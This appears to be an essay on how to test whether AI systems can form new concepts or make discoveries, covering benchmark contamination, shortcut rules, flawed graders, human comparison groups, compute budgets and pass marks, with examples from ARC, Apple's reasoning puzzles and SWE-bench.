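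The examiner has to hide the answer from an ordinary modern model, because the answer was in its training data. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without their field's terms and ask models to reconstruct the solution. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests how well this kind of disguise works. A model with 20 billion parameters was given two rival explanations for the same findings and had to choose the one that reinterpreted them, such as Einstein's relativity over Lorentz's ether theory. Three of the five episodes came from history, and the researchers made up the other two.

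The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when the episodes kept their original names. When every name was replaced, it chose correctly in 48%, about the rate expected from guessing. Relativity was the exception. The model was still right 12 times out of 12 with the names replaced, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the surrounding symbols are called.

The result is a reason not to use relativity to test any model that has read about it. The rest of the drop is harder to explain by memory alone, because the model also did much better on the two made-up episodes when they had names (83% correct, against 25% without), and those episodes have no history to remember. The names may have hinted at which explanation was which. So a disguise can fail to hide a famous answer and also remove words that an honest solver would have used.

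### What a failure is worth

In the earlier calculation of what a test result is worth, *a* was the pass rate among systems with the ingredient and *b* the pass rate among systems without it. If the test is to discover general relativity, *a* must be tiny, because thousands of physicists in 1911 had the human capacity for forming concepts and almost none came near the theory.

Suppose that, with a clean corpus, a system that has the ingredient has a 2% chance of passing and a system without it has a 0.1% chance. If an examiner starts out thinking a system is 50% likely to have the ingredient, a failure lowers that only to 49.5%, while a pass raises it to about 95%. But if there is also a 10% chance that a leak gives any system the answer, a pass raises it to just 54%. Rediscovering a great theory therefore works poorly as an entrance requirement, because failing is very weak evidence that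 a system lacks the ingredient, even though a pass with a clean corpus would be strong evidence that it has it.

Today's date-limited models are also too weak for a failure to count as evidence. Levine and colleagues found that with the same amount of computation, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI-based scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which they think would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Few people would have expected that system to discover relativity, even with the whole web to learn from.

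Defenders of the test can point out that Einstein had read far fewer than 260 billion tokens, but that reply turns the test into one of data efficiency. If a model fails because it can't learn physics from the available books, its failure doesn't show whether a model that had learned the physics could form a new concept.

An examiner could use Zahavy's division of the work to add a control. The examiner would first give the model Einstein's assumptions and ask it to derive their consequences, then give a fresh copy of the model the same materials without the assumptions. Failure at the second task is evidence of a missing jump only if the model can do the first. A model whose best program changes one symbol almost certainly can't do the first task.

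Evans suggests two ways to get stronger models. Developers could train a model on clean old text, have it paraphrase that text, and train a better model on the enlarged corpus. They could also choose a recent cutoff, for which far more text exists. A model with a 2019 cutoff, for example, would be much stronger than talkie, and the examiner could test it on many modest discoveries from later years instead of a single great one. Ordinary competent researchers made those discoveries, so the value of a would be higher and failures would mean more.

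### Proving a result and introducing a concept

An open problem in mathematics avoids leaks because nobody has written down the answer. But solving one is different from introducing a concept, as a small puzzle illustrates. If you cut two opposite corners off an 8-by-8 grid, you can't cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. One way to prove this is to have a computer check every possible arrangement.

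Another way to solve the puzzle is to colour the squares alternately black and white. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Colours aren't part of the original puzzle, so whoever thought of them introduced a concept. The same concept settles the puzzle on a 100-by-100 grid, which no computer could search. Software that checks proofs would accept both arguments and has no basis for ranking the second higher.

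In his dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, Demski considers how far a system could get without such concepts. He borrows an audience member's phrase, the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, for everything that follows from combining what people already know. He adds an inductive closure, which includes the generalisations that existing data support, and imagines a system that alternates between the two. Such a system could prove an enormous number of new theorems. In Demski's view, it might also go well beyond human performance, and perhaps be dangerous, even without the kind of creativity Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

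According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis thinks that AI must come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve existing ones.

Benson-Tilsen predicted that language models would not come up with many concepts that mathematicians find interesting. A reader of the dialogue offered Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as evidence against the sceptics. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, a computer scores the results, and the best versions go on to the next round. The system found a way to multiply certain matrices (tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications than any earlier method. Benson-Tilsen did not dispute that the method was new. He said he would expect many such gains wherever a machine can work through large amounts of algebra, and that producing concepts would be a much stronger sign of general intelligence. Demski was also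 unsurprised, because he already expected language models to make a search more efficient by guessing where to look.

Another reader later asked whether AI solutions to open problems had changed Benson-Tilsen's mind. He replied that they had changed it very little, and that he avoids claims about whether AI can "do research" because the category mixes easy work with hard. He then raised the same doubt about his own prediction. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking lots of concepts from models' reasoning and building on them. But interesting concepts might also turn out to be a mixed category, some of which machines can find without being much closer to general intelligence.

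He said this before conceding that any such concepts had appeared, so he did not change the criterion after AI had met it. But it makes the prediction less useful as a test, because "many" is not a specific number and his main claim could survive even if the prediction were fully refuted. He could fix this by describing in advance the kind of concept that would count. For instance, a concept might have to come from a model that nobody had told where to look, and then help solve problems in another field.

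### New results in mathematics

The best evidence against the prediction so far came in May 2026, when an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called it real conceptual progress. He thought the system had introduced some small new abstractions as it worked, rather than simply searching by brute force. But he added that it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature and had not made an unexpected leap as Einstein did.

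Mullainathan is a demanding judge who worked on the experiment in which a network predicted planets' orbits without finding Newton's law of force. His opinion suggests that proving and forming concepts are less separate than the domino puzzle makes them look, because a long proof may require several small concepts. However, a few small abstractions in one disproof are far fewer than "many concepts", and mathematicians have to use those abstractions elsewhere before anyone can say how valuable they are.

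A famous success is also weak evidence of how often a system fails. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set addresses this by fixing its 68 open problems in advance. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two of them, or about 3%. A low rate should be expected on problems that mathematicians had left unsolved, and two solutions are enough to refute the claim that AI can never settle an open question. But the set counts solutions, so one found by exhaustive calculation counts as much as one that introduces a useful idea.

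In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to TNW, OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

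A Lean proof settles only some of an examiner's questions. If the software accepts it, the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions, and readers don't have to trust OpenAI's mathematicians. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because a slightly wrong definition can make a hard theorem easy. Lean also doesn't check whether the theorem was already known, who chose the question, or whether the argument contains a valuable idea. To calculate a success rate from the count of 722 manuscripts, an examiner would need to know how many problems the model attempted.

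The most useful evidence on Benson-Tilsen's prediction would be a definition in the manuscripts that other mathematicians adopt. Mathematicians can confirm a proof within weeks, but they often need years to learn whether a new concept is useful.

### Who made the discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen then gave a different account, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

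The two accounts can both be true, since "helped" covers anything from noticing an overlooked pattern to polishing the group's own conclusion. A laboratory can confirm that an enzyme does what someone claims, but not who had the idea. To determine that, an examiner needs a record of what the scientists told the model, what it proposed, and which proposals they had already considered. A better check is to run the same model again without the group's findings. If it no longer proposes the system, the findings supplied an essential part of the discovery. If it still does, the examiner must rule out that the model had information about the work from another source.

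Even with a complete record, people may disagree about how new an idea was, because a good idea often looks obvious once someone has explained it. After seeing the coloured grid, most people find it hard to believe they could have missed it. A sceptic can also trace almost any discovery to earlier ideas. Einstein took the geometry of curved space from nineteenth-century mathematicians, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, so a test that disqualifies a machine for combining existing ideas would disqualify him too.

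Evans suggests using date-limited models to judge originality without hindsight. A model trained on text from before a discovery assigns some probability to a statement of the new idea, and the statement's surprise, in bits, is −log2 of that probability. A probability of one in a million is about 20 bits of surprise. If a hint raises the probability to one in a thousand, about 10 bits remain, so the hint supplied half of what was missing. The same calculation could show how much of an AI's discovery was already in the scientists' prompt.

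This measure applies only to ideas that experts have found to be correct, because a model gives nonsense as low a probability as it gives genius. Unusual wording also makes a familiar idea look original, so the examiner should average the score over several ways of stating the idea. A weak model gives a low probability to many ideas that a well-read person of the time would have expected, so the score's accuracy is limited by how well the model represents what people already knew.

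## How a test comes to measure the wrong capability

A modern footnote in a corpus of old physics can give a model the idea it was supposed to reach by itself. The model could then pass without the capacity the examiner wants to detect, which is a false pass. In a false failure, a system has the capacity but fails for an unrelated reason, such as a harness discarding its plans between moves. Each error makes the corresponding result less informative, and guarding against one often makes the other more likely.

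### Questions the model has seen before

A test is contaminated when its items, or close variants of them, are in a system's training data. An examiner can check for contamination by writing new items and seeing how far the score falls. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five models on 400 public puzzles from version 1 of ARC-AGI and on 50 new puzzles that the researchers had made. GPT-5.4 solved 84% of the public puzzles and 31% of the new ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 64%. Claude's training data reportedly included the public puzzles, and the researchers think the other models were probably trained on them too.

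Contamination may not explain the whole fall, because the new puzzles are probably harder. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it, but they did not measure how often people succeed.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, points out that people scored higher on the 2025 exam of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 exam, but models scored lower. If the 2025 exam was no harder, the models may have been helped on the 2024 exam by having seen it in training. Different people took the two exams, so the comparison is only suggestive.

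New private items take a lot of work to create. For each of the 50 puzzles, someone had to write one program that generates examples and another that checks answers, and a colleague inspected at least 50 of the examples. The results are still imprecise: Claude's score of 64% has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 73%. The puzzles are now public, so later models can train on them.

A program can produce test items with less work. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator that combines a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as recolouring whatever lies inside a rectangle. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles, then reviewed them all by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples. But every puzzle is built from the same set of parts, and a developer who has the generator can train a model on as many similar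 puzzles as the generator can produce.

### Practice on similar questions

A model can benefit from practice on similar items even if it has never seen the exact item on a test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to ARC, reports that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to score 24% on version 2. It also reports that every type of method scored two to three times lower on version 2 than on version 1, as one would expect if developers had fitted their systems to one family of puzzles.

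Greater difficulty could produce the same drop. People's average score fell much less, to 60% on version 2 from published averages of 64% to 77% on version 1, but they also took about ten times as long on each puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet tell how much of the progress within each version comes from better reasoning and how much from contamination or tuning to the benchmark.

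A more direct check is to change how the items look. Models usually receive the colours in ARC grids as digits. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on version 1 and from 23% to 15% on version 2. The researchers attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles in the usual format.

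Another explanation is that models see tables of digits far more often than grids of punctuation. If so, a model with no ARC practice would also do worse with symbols, and the new format would cause false failures. Testing a model without that practice in both formats would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without using the capacity the test is meant to measure. The grammar-book test allowed one, because models could translate from the example sentences and ignore the explanations.

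In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style tasks, the input is a row of colours, coded as numbers, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to find the least frequent values, sort them by size and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and produced the right answer. Both rules give 5 for the row 2, 5, 8, but for 5, 2, 8 the middle value is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5.

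Beger and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in 480 tasks by asking models to state their rule along with each answer, then comparing it with the rule the puzzle designers intended. OpenAI's o3, given the grids as digits and able to run Python code, got 75.6% of them right, slightly more than people, who got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on something unintended, compared with about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people.

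The human figure could be too low. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids, and if all of those were unintended, the figure would be about 26%. People also saw coloured pictures, so they had no digits to sort. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts.

Asking for rules takes a lot of work. The team classified 5,760 model answers by hand, and when four members independently judged a sample, any two agreed about 85% of the time. A model might also state a rule it did not use, although the answer matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the team checked. Across three runs of the same task, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases. The overall rates were stable, so they are more reliable than the classification of any single answer.

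Adding test grids is a simpler way to catch a shortcut, because a rule that works by coincidence will eventually fail. Mondorf and colleagues gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of ConceptARC's three. They tested only models with publicly available weights, and the best one solved 63% of the grids but got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If the model either knew a rule perfectly or didn't know it at all, both figures would be about 63%. If its successes were independent, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The actual result suggests that the model used rules that work only on some grids, applied rules carelessly, or both. A solver who understood every rule but made careless mistakes on 3% of the grids would still fail to get all ten right on about a quarter of the puzzles.

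### Five uses of one rule

A teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorised a method can ask the pupil to use it in another way. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues did this with ARC puzzles. After seeing a puzzle's examples, a model had to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five further examples follow it
- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example without changing too much of it
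- work backwards from an output to an input that could have produced it

The table shows how often each model solved the standard puzzle and how often it succeeded at all five uses. The fourth column is the product of the model's success rates on the five uses, which is how often it would be expected to succeed at all five if its successes were independent.

| Model | Public: standard puzzle | Public: all five uses | Public: expected if independent | New: standard puzzle | New: all five uses |
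|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

Much of the gap between the standard score and the five-use score comes from requiring five successes instead of one. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at each use on 76% to 88% of the public puzzles, not far below its standard score of 89%. So a model that can solve a familiar puzzle can usually do any one of the related tasks, but it often fails at least one of the five.

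The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already succeeded at all five uses, to see whether varying the use exposes more failures than repeating it. Trying each use once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when the model repeated a single use five times. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it depends heavily on one task, making up an example. Without that task, the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%.

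The study's tables contain better evidence that models don't apply their rules reliably. Some models wrote a program that gave the right output for all of a puzzle's examples, so they had apparently found the rule. On the public puzzles, they still failed to make up a valid new example 16% of the time and failed to work backwards 10% of the time. On the new puzzles, the rates were about 40% and 30%, though from only 128 cases each. In more than a third of the invalid examples for public puzzles, the model's answer matched its program, which means it was consistently following a slightly different rule. In the rest, the answer didn't match the program.

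However, each task began in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again every time. A person answering the same questions would usually still have the rule in mind. Some contradictions may therefore come from the model inferring different rules in different conversations. Asking all five questions in one conversation would show how many. The study also has no human scores on the five uses, so nobody knows how many of these mistakes a person would make.

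### Many attempts and many candidates

A system can also pass by making many guesses if it can check them. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, 300 independent guesses have about a 95% chance of including a right one. In ARC puzzles, a system can check a candidate rule by testing whether it reproduces the examples. Vahdati and colleagues say that version 1 was vulnerable to this kind of search because most of its puzzles take only one or two steps. They estimate that o3's high score cost $4,500 a puzzle.

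An examiner can measure how much extra attempts help by giving two systems the same budget. Shojaee and colleagues compared models that reason at length before answering with versions that don't, and allowed both the same number of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the versions without long reasoning did about as well when they could spend their tokens on several attempts and needed only one to be right. On logic puzzles of moderate difficulty, the reasoning models still did better. The comparison favours repeated guessing because it assumes that someone can pick out the right answer.

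Matching a machine's budget to a person's is hard because tokens, money and minutes are different units. A tight limit can also make a model fail a test of a capability it has. Without a reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4.6's score on all five *PotARCin* uses of the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. Identical settings may not lead to the same token use. Beger and colleagues set every model to low effort, but Claude used about twice as many tokens as Gemini or GPT-5.4 on the new puzzles, where it scored highest.

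Selection can inflate a score without anyone cheating. Developers try many models, prompts and harnesses and keep the ones that score best. This is one way Goodhart's law operates, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The retest of GPT-5.4 shows how large the effect can be. The 20 puzzles were in the sample because the model had passed all five uses once, so its initial success rate on them was necessarily 100%. Over ten new rounds, it averaged 70% and failed at least once on 15 of the 20. Part of the drop comes from the researchers leaving out puzzles with trivially simple rules.

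The same thing happens with competing systems. Vahdati and colleagues report that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 ARC competition. Suppose each had entered a system that solves 20% of such puzzles on average, and the test had 100 puzzles. The best system would have scored about 34% by luck alone, and would probably have scored around 20% on a new set of puzzles.

For this reason, the ARC competition gives teams feedback on one set of puzzles and ranks them on a separate, hidden set. This works less well if organisers reuse the hidden set, because developers can use each published score to decide which approaches to keep. Using separate sets also can't prevent the whole field from specialising in coloured-grid puzzles.

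### Competence that a test fails to show

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it shows on a particular occasion. He argued that a machine's strange mistakes may be false failures, caused by superficial limits on showing what it knows, just as a child may understand a word before being able to say it. He called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which the examiner gives machines human limits, gives people the machines' limits, or adapts the task to each.

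When Beger and colleagues gave models the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures instead of digits, o3's score fell from 77.1% to 5.6% without Python and to 29.2% with it. But o3 with Python stated the intended rule for 40% of the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated it for 23.5% but produced only 5.8% of the grids correctly. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so the score partly measured how well they read images. Asking for rules had also exposed false passes when the models worked from digits.

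An examiner can also wrongly fail a solver by expecting a rule that the examples don't imply. In one ARC puzzle, every grid is three squares wide, and the position of a grey square determines the colour of its row. An existing program for generating further examples also produces wider grids, which it divides into three regions. This fits the original examples, but a solver has no particular reason to guess it. When *PotARCin* tested the models' programs on broader examples of this kind, the success rate fell to about 3%. It therefore used a generator that stays closer to the original puzzles.

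### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses when puzzles become complex enough. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini began to fail at around seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, and giving them the solution method did not help.

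Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 15 disks needs about 328,000 tokens, but some of the models could write no more than 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Many textbooks include the method, so the models may have memorized the program.

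Another objection concerned River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, but the study included such cases and counted them as failures.

Apple's revised paper omits Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and no longer relies on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the output limit can't explain the remaining failures. An eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and the models typically made their first error around move 40. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before reaching the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short because they misjudged how much they could write.

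Occasional slips don't fully explain the pattern either. If a model averaged one error every 40 moves regardless of the puzzle's size, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks, so its error rate must have risen with more disks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is simpler than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back until everyone is over. The model had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.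 It easily solved the small puzzles with a boat for two, although Apple's models had already failed on that kind of puzzle with three pairs.

The critics were therefore right about the impossible puzzles, and not all reasoning models failed at three pairs. The Tower of Hanoi failure persisted in models of early 2025, even without long answers. This is evidence that those models could not reliably carry out a long procedure unaided, but it is little evidence of whether they could learn a new one. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam that makes students integrate by hand. The comparison is fair if the aim is to test unaided reasoning, but a test of what a complete system can do should allow tools.

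### Faults in the marking

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. A model writes a repair, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

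The two faults can make each other worse. If a test accepts only repairs that closely follow the original programmer's, a model that has memorised the original repair will pass, while one that finds a different correct repair will fail. Experts who check only the failed items will find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient, because models pass them. The examiner therefore also has to check a sample of the passes.

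*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, readers may mistake a chance difference in scores for a difference in ability. On a benchmark of 100 questions, for example, scores of 60 and 66 are too close to show that one model is better.

Varying the format helps with many of these problems, but the examiner has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a system with the capacity has a 90% chance of passing in each of five formats, a system without it has a 20% chance, and the results are independent. If a system has to pass all five, 41% of those with the capacity will fail. If one pass is enough, 67% of those without it will pass. Requiring at least three passes reduces these error rates to about 1% and 6%. Real results are not independent, so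 the improvement would be smaller.

### Whether a shortcut that always works is still a shortcut

In the ARC puzzle described earlier, squares enclosed by green turn yellow. A person may simply see which squares are inside. A program can start at the edge of the grid, spread through every neighbouring square that isn't green, and colour the black squares it can't reach yellow. Beger and colleagues found that models often stated rules of this kind, which search for a path to the edge, and classed these rules as unintended.

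Claude's rule of sorting the digits fails when the colours have different numbers, but the path rule works on every grid, whatever the colours or shapes, because a square is enclosed exactly when no path leads out. There is no reason to mark it down in a functional test limited to such grids. A method isn't the only legitimate one just because the designers intended it. Beger and colleagues themselves say that unintended rules are not incorrect, and that reasoning unlike a person's is sometimes desirable, such as for finding new patterns in scientific data.

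They care about the difference because people's concepts carry over to other situations. Milk is inside a glass even though the top is open. In a side-view drawing of the glass, a path leads from the milk to the edge of the picture, so the milk would count as outside under the path rule.

Models may also form general concepts that differ from the ones designers have in mind. Mondorf and colleagues found that models' internal activity grouped puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement, even when the rules were otherwise very different. It grouped them much less by ideas such as inside and outside. A model organised this way has learned something that applies across many puzzles, but the grouping alone doesn't show that it uses this knowledge to solve them.

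Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on which situations the claim covers. A system that uses the path rule has the capacity if the claim is about enclosed areas on a grid. To test the claim that a system understands "inside" as people do, the examiner has to include cases like the open glass, and say so before the test.

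## Setting the pass mark and specifying a whole test

After choosing a task, an examiner still has to decide which people to compare with the machine, how much it may cost to run the machine, what result counts as a pass, and who may change the rules. Any of these choices can turn the same performance from a failure into a pass.

### Which people to compare with

For *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues recruited 1,729 people online and gave each of them a few of the 800 public puzzles from version 1 of ARC-AGI. On the harder 400 puzzles, people were right 47.8% of the time on their first attempt and 64.2% of the time within three attempts. About ten people tried each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 98.8% of cases. Someone could therefore accurately report human performance as 48%, 64% or 99%, depending on which measure they chose.

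The 99% is the score of a panel that gets credit for a puzzle whenever any member solves it. A machine compared with that panel should get about ten separate tries at each puzzle on the same terms.

A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, notes that ARC Prize's human scores for the first two versions of its test mean different things. The 98% for version 1 came from one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. The 100% for version 2 means that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved at least part of it. The post estimates that the average tester scored 53% or lower on the puzzles ARC Prize uses to rank models. ARC Prize (2026) launched version 3 with the claim "Humans score 100%", which also rests on two successes per game. This rule lets in some puzzles that most people can't solve. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there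 is a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. If the claim is that people in general have the missing ingredient, the examiner should compare the machine with ordinary people and take their failures into account. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, 16.7% of the people who tried the harder puzzles solved none of them. If those people have the ingredient, the puzzles failed to detect it, and an examiner who requires a near-perfect score from a machine is requiring more than the ingredient.

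In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They chose adults because real work draws on knowledge that people develop through schooling and experience. The same sample would be wrong for a claim about how children learn. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) want to use everyone alive. They grade each question on a logarithmic scale, by the share of people who would get it right. With a base of 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the people who took each test. They checked this method by predicting the results of whole samples from subgroups, which is easier than predicting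 how untested people would do.

Recruitment and pay matter whichever group the examiner chooses. About a quarter of the people who started the harder ARC puzzles quit early. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average would be 55.9% if the quitters had failed everything they left unfinished and 68.9% if they had solved it all. The testers for version 2 had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each success, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles than by persisting. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that some testers of the later games rushed through them in this way, and ARC Prize excluded their sessions. A test of learning needs the same information that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires developers to state: the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, and how their test differed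 from the machine's.

### What the machine may spend

Money is a poor common measure of effort, though it is the most obvious one. The forum post notes that GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of version 2's puzzles at $1.90 each, while people received $5 per solved puzzle and at least $115 for attending, and concludes that AI had become more cost-efficient. But the payment to people reflects what it takes to get them to a testing centre, and the price of a model's output depends on what its developer chooses to charge. A dollar budget also buys more as computing gets cheaper, so a model that fails under a $1 limit this year could pass next year without learning any better.

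Counting only the examples or actions a learner uses avoids this problem and suits a claim about data efficiency, but it doesn't satisfy someone who, like Byrnes, wants to count imagined practice too. An examiner can run the test at two or three computing budgets and publish every result. If a model passes at the lowest budget, heavy computation is less likely to explain its success.

The examiner also has to decide which tools the machine may use. Burnell and colleagues think it is increasingly impractical to test a model apart from its tools and software, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. They recommend testing the whole system, but acknowledge that the same model then seems more intelligent with better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They would give people taking the test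 the same instructions and tools as the machine.

### Learning curves that cross

Suppose a person and a model learn to sort unfamiliar objects. The table gives invented scores after different numbers of examples.

| Examples seen | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 60% | 45% |
| 16 | 70% | 70% |
| 64 | 80% | 95% |

Each fourfold increase in examples adds 10 points to the person's score and 25 to the model's. If the pass mark is 60%, the person needs 4 examples and the model about 9, so the person is 2.3 times as data-efficient. If the pass mark is 80%, the person needs 64 examples and the model about 28, so the model is 2.3 times as data-efficient. At 70% they tie. Which learner counts as more data-efficient therefore depends on where the examiner sets the pass mark.

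Averaging the scores doesn't remove the choice. The person has the higher average over all four rows, 65% to 57.5%. Without the first row, both average 70%. If the examiner measures improvement, the model does better, gaining 75 points to the person's 30, partly because it started so low.

A single ratio, such as Patel's million-fold gap, describes two learners at every level of performance only if one always needs the same multiple of the other's data. Otherwise it applies only to the level at which it was measured. The examiner should publish the whole curve of performance against number of examples and say in advance which part matters. The first few examples matter most for a claim about learning from little data, while the later ones matter more to an employer who can supply plenty of examples and needs the job done well.

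### What a pass mark loses

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between classificatory, comparative and quantitative concepts, which helps to explain the problem. "Hot" is classificatory, "hotter" is comparative and temperature is quantitative. A pass mark turns a numerical score back into a class, either pass or fail.

Suppose the pass mark is 80%. A system that scores 79% fails, as does one that scores 20%, while one that scores 81% passes. On a test of 100 questions, chance alone can reverse the result. A system that would answer 78% of all such questions correctly has about a 36% chance of reaching 80 on this set, and one that would answer 82% correctly has about a 26% chance of falling short. A pass mark also makes steady progress look sudden. If four successive models score 65%, 72%, 79% and 86%, the first three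 fail and the fourth passes, although the score rose by 7 points each time.

A forum commenter similarly complained in *momom2's shortform* that ARC-AGI-3's score is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a system matches the best humans. That is an overstatement, since slower solutions earn partial credit, but the cap on each level's score does hide most of any advantage a system has over people.

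Some decisions still need a yes or no, such as whether to release a system. The pass mark should then depend on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a dangerous learner would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should take precautions once the probability of danger exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who wants to announce that a machine learns as well as people do should require a much higher probability, so the same learning curve can be enough to justify the precautions but not the announcement.

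### Criteria for a definition, and rules for changing it

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes criteria for judging whether a definition of AGI can settle public claims that someone has built it. There are five:

- Competent evaluators could agree on whether a system meets the definition.
- The definition requires breadth, either across subjects fixed in advance or through transfer to unfamiliar conditions.
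- It states whether the system has to set its own goals.
- It specifies the standard or the comparison group.
- Its meaning stays comparable over time, and nobody can change it retrospectively.

Each criterion is rated high, partial or low, and the ratings are not combined into a total. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the rules. The public should know about any financial interest, although having one doesn't make a definition wrong.

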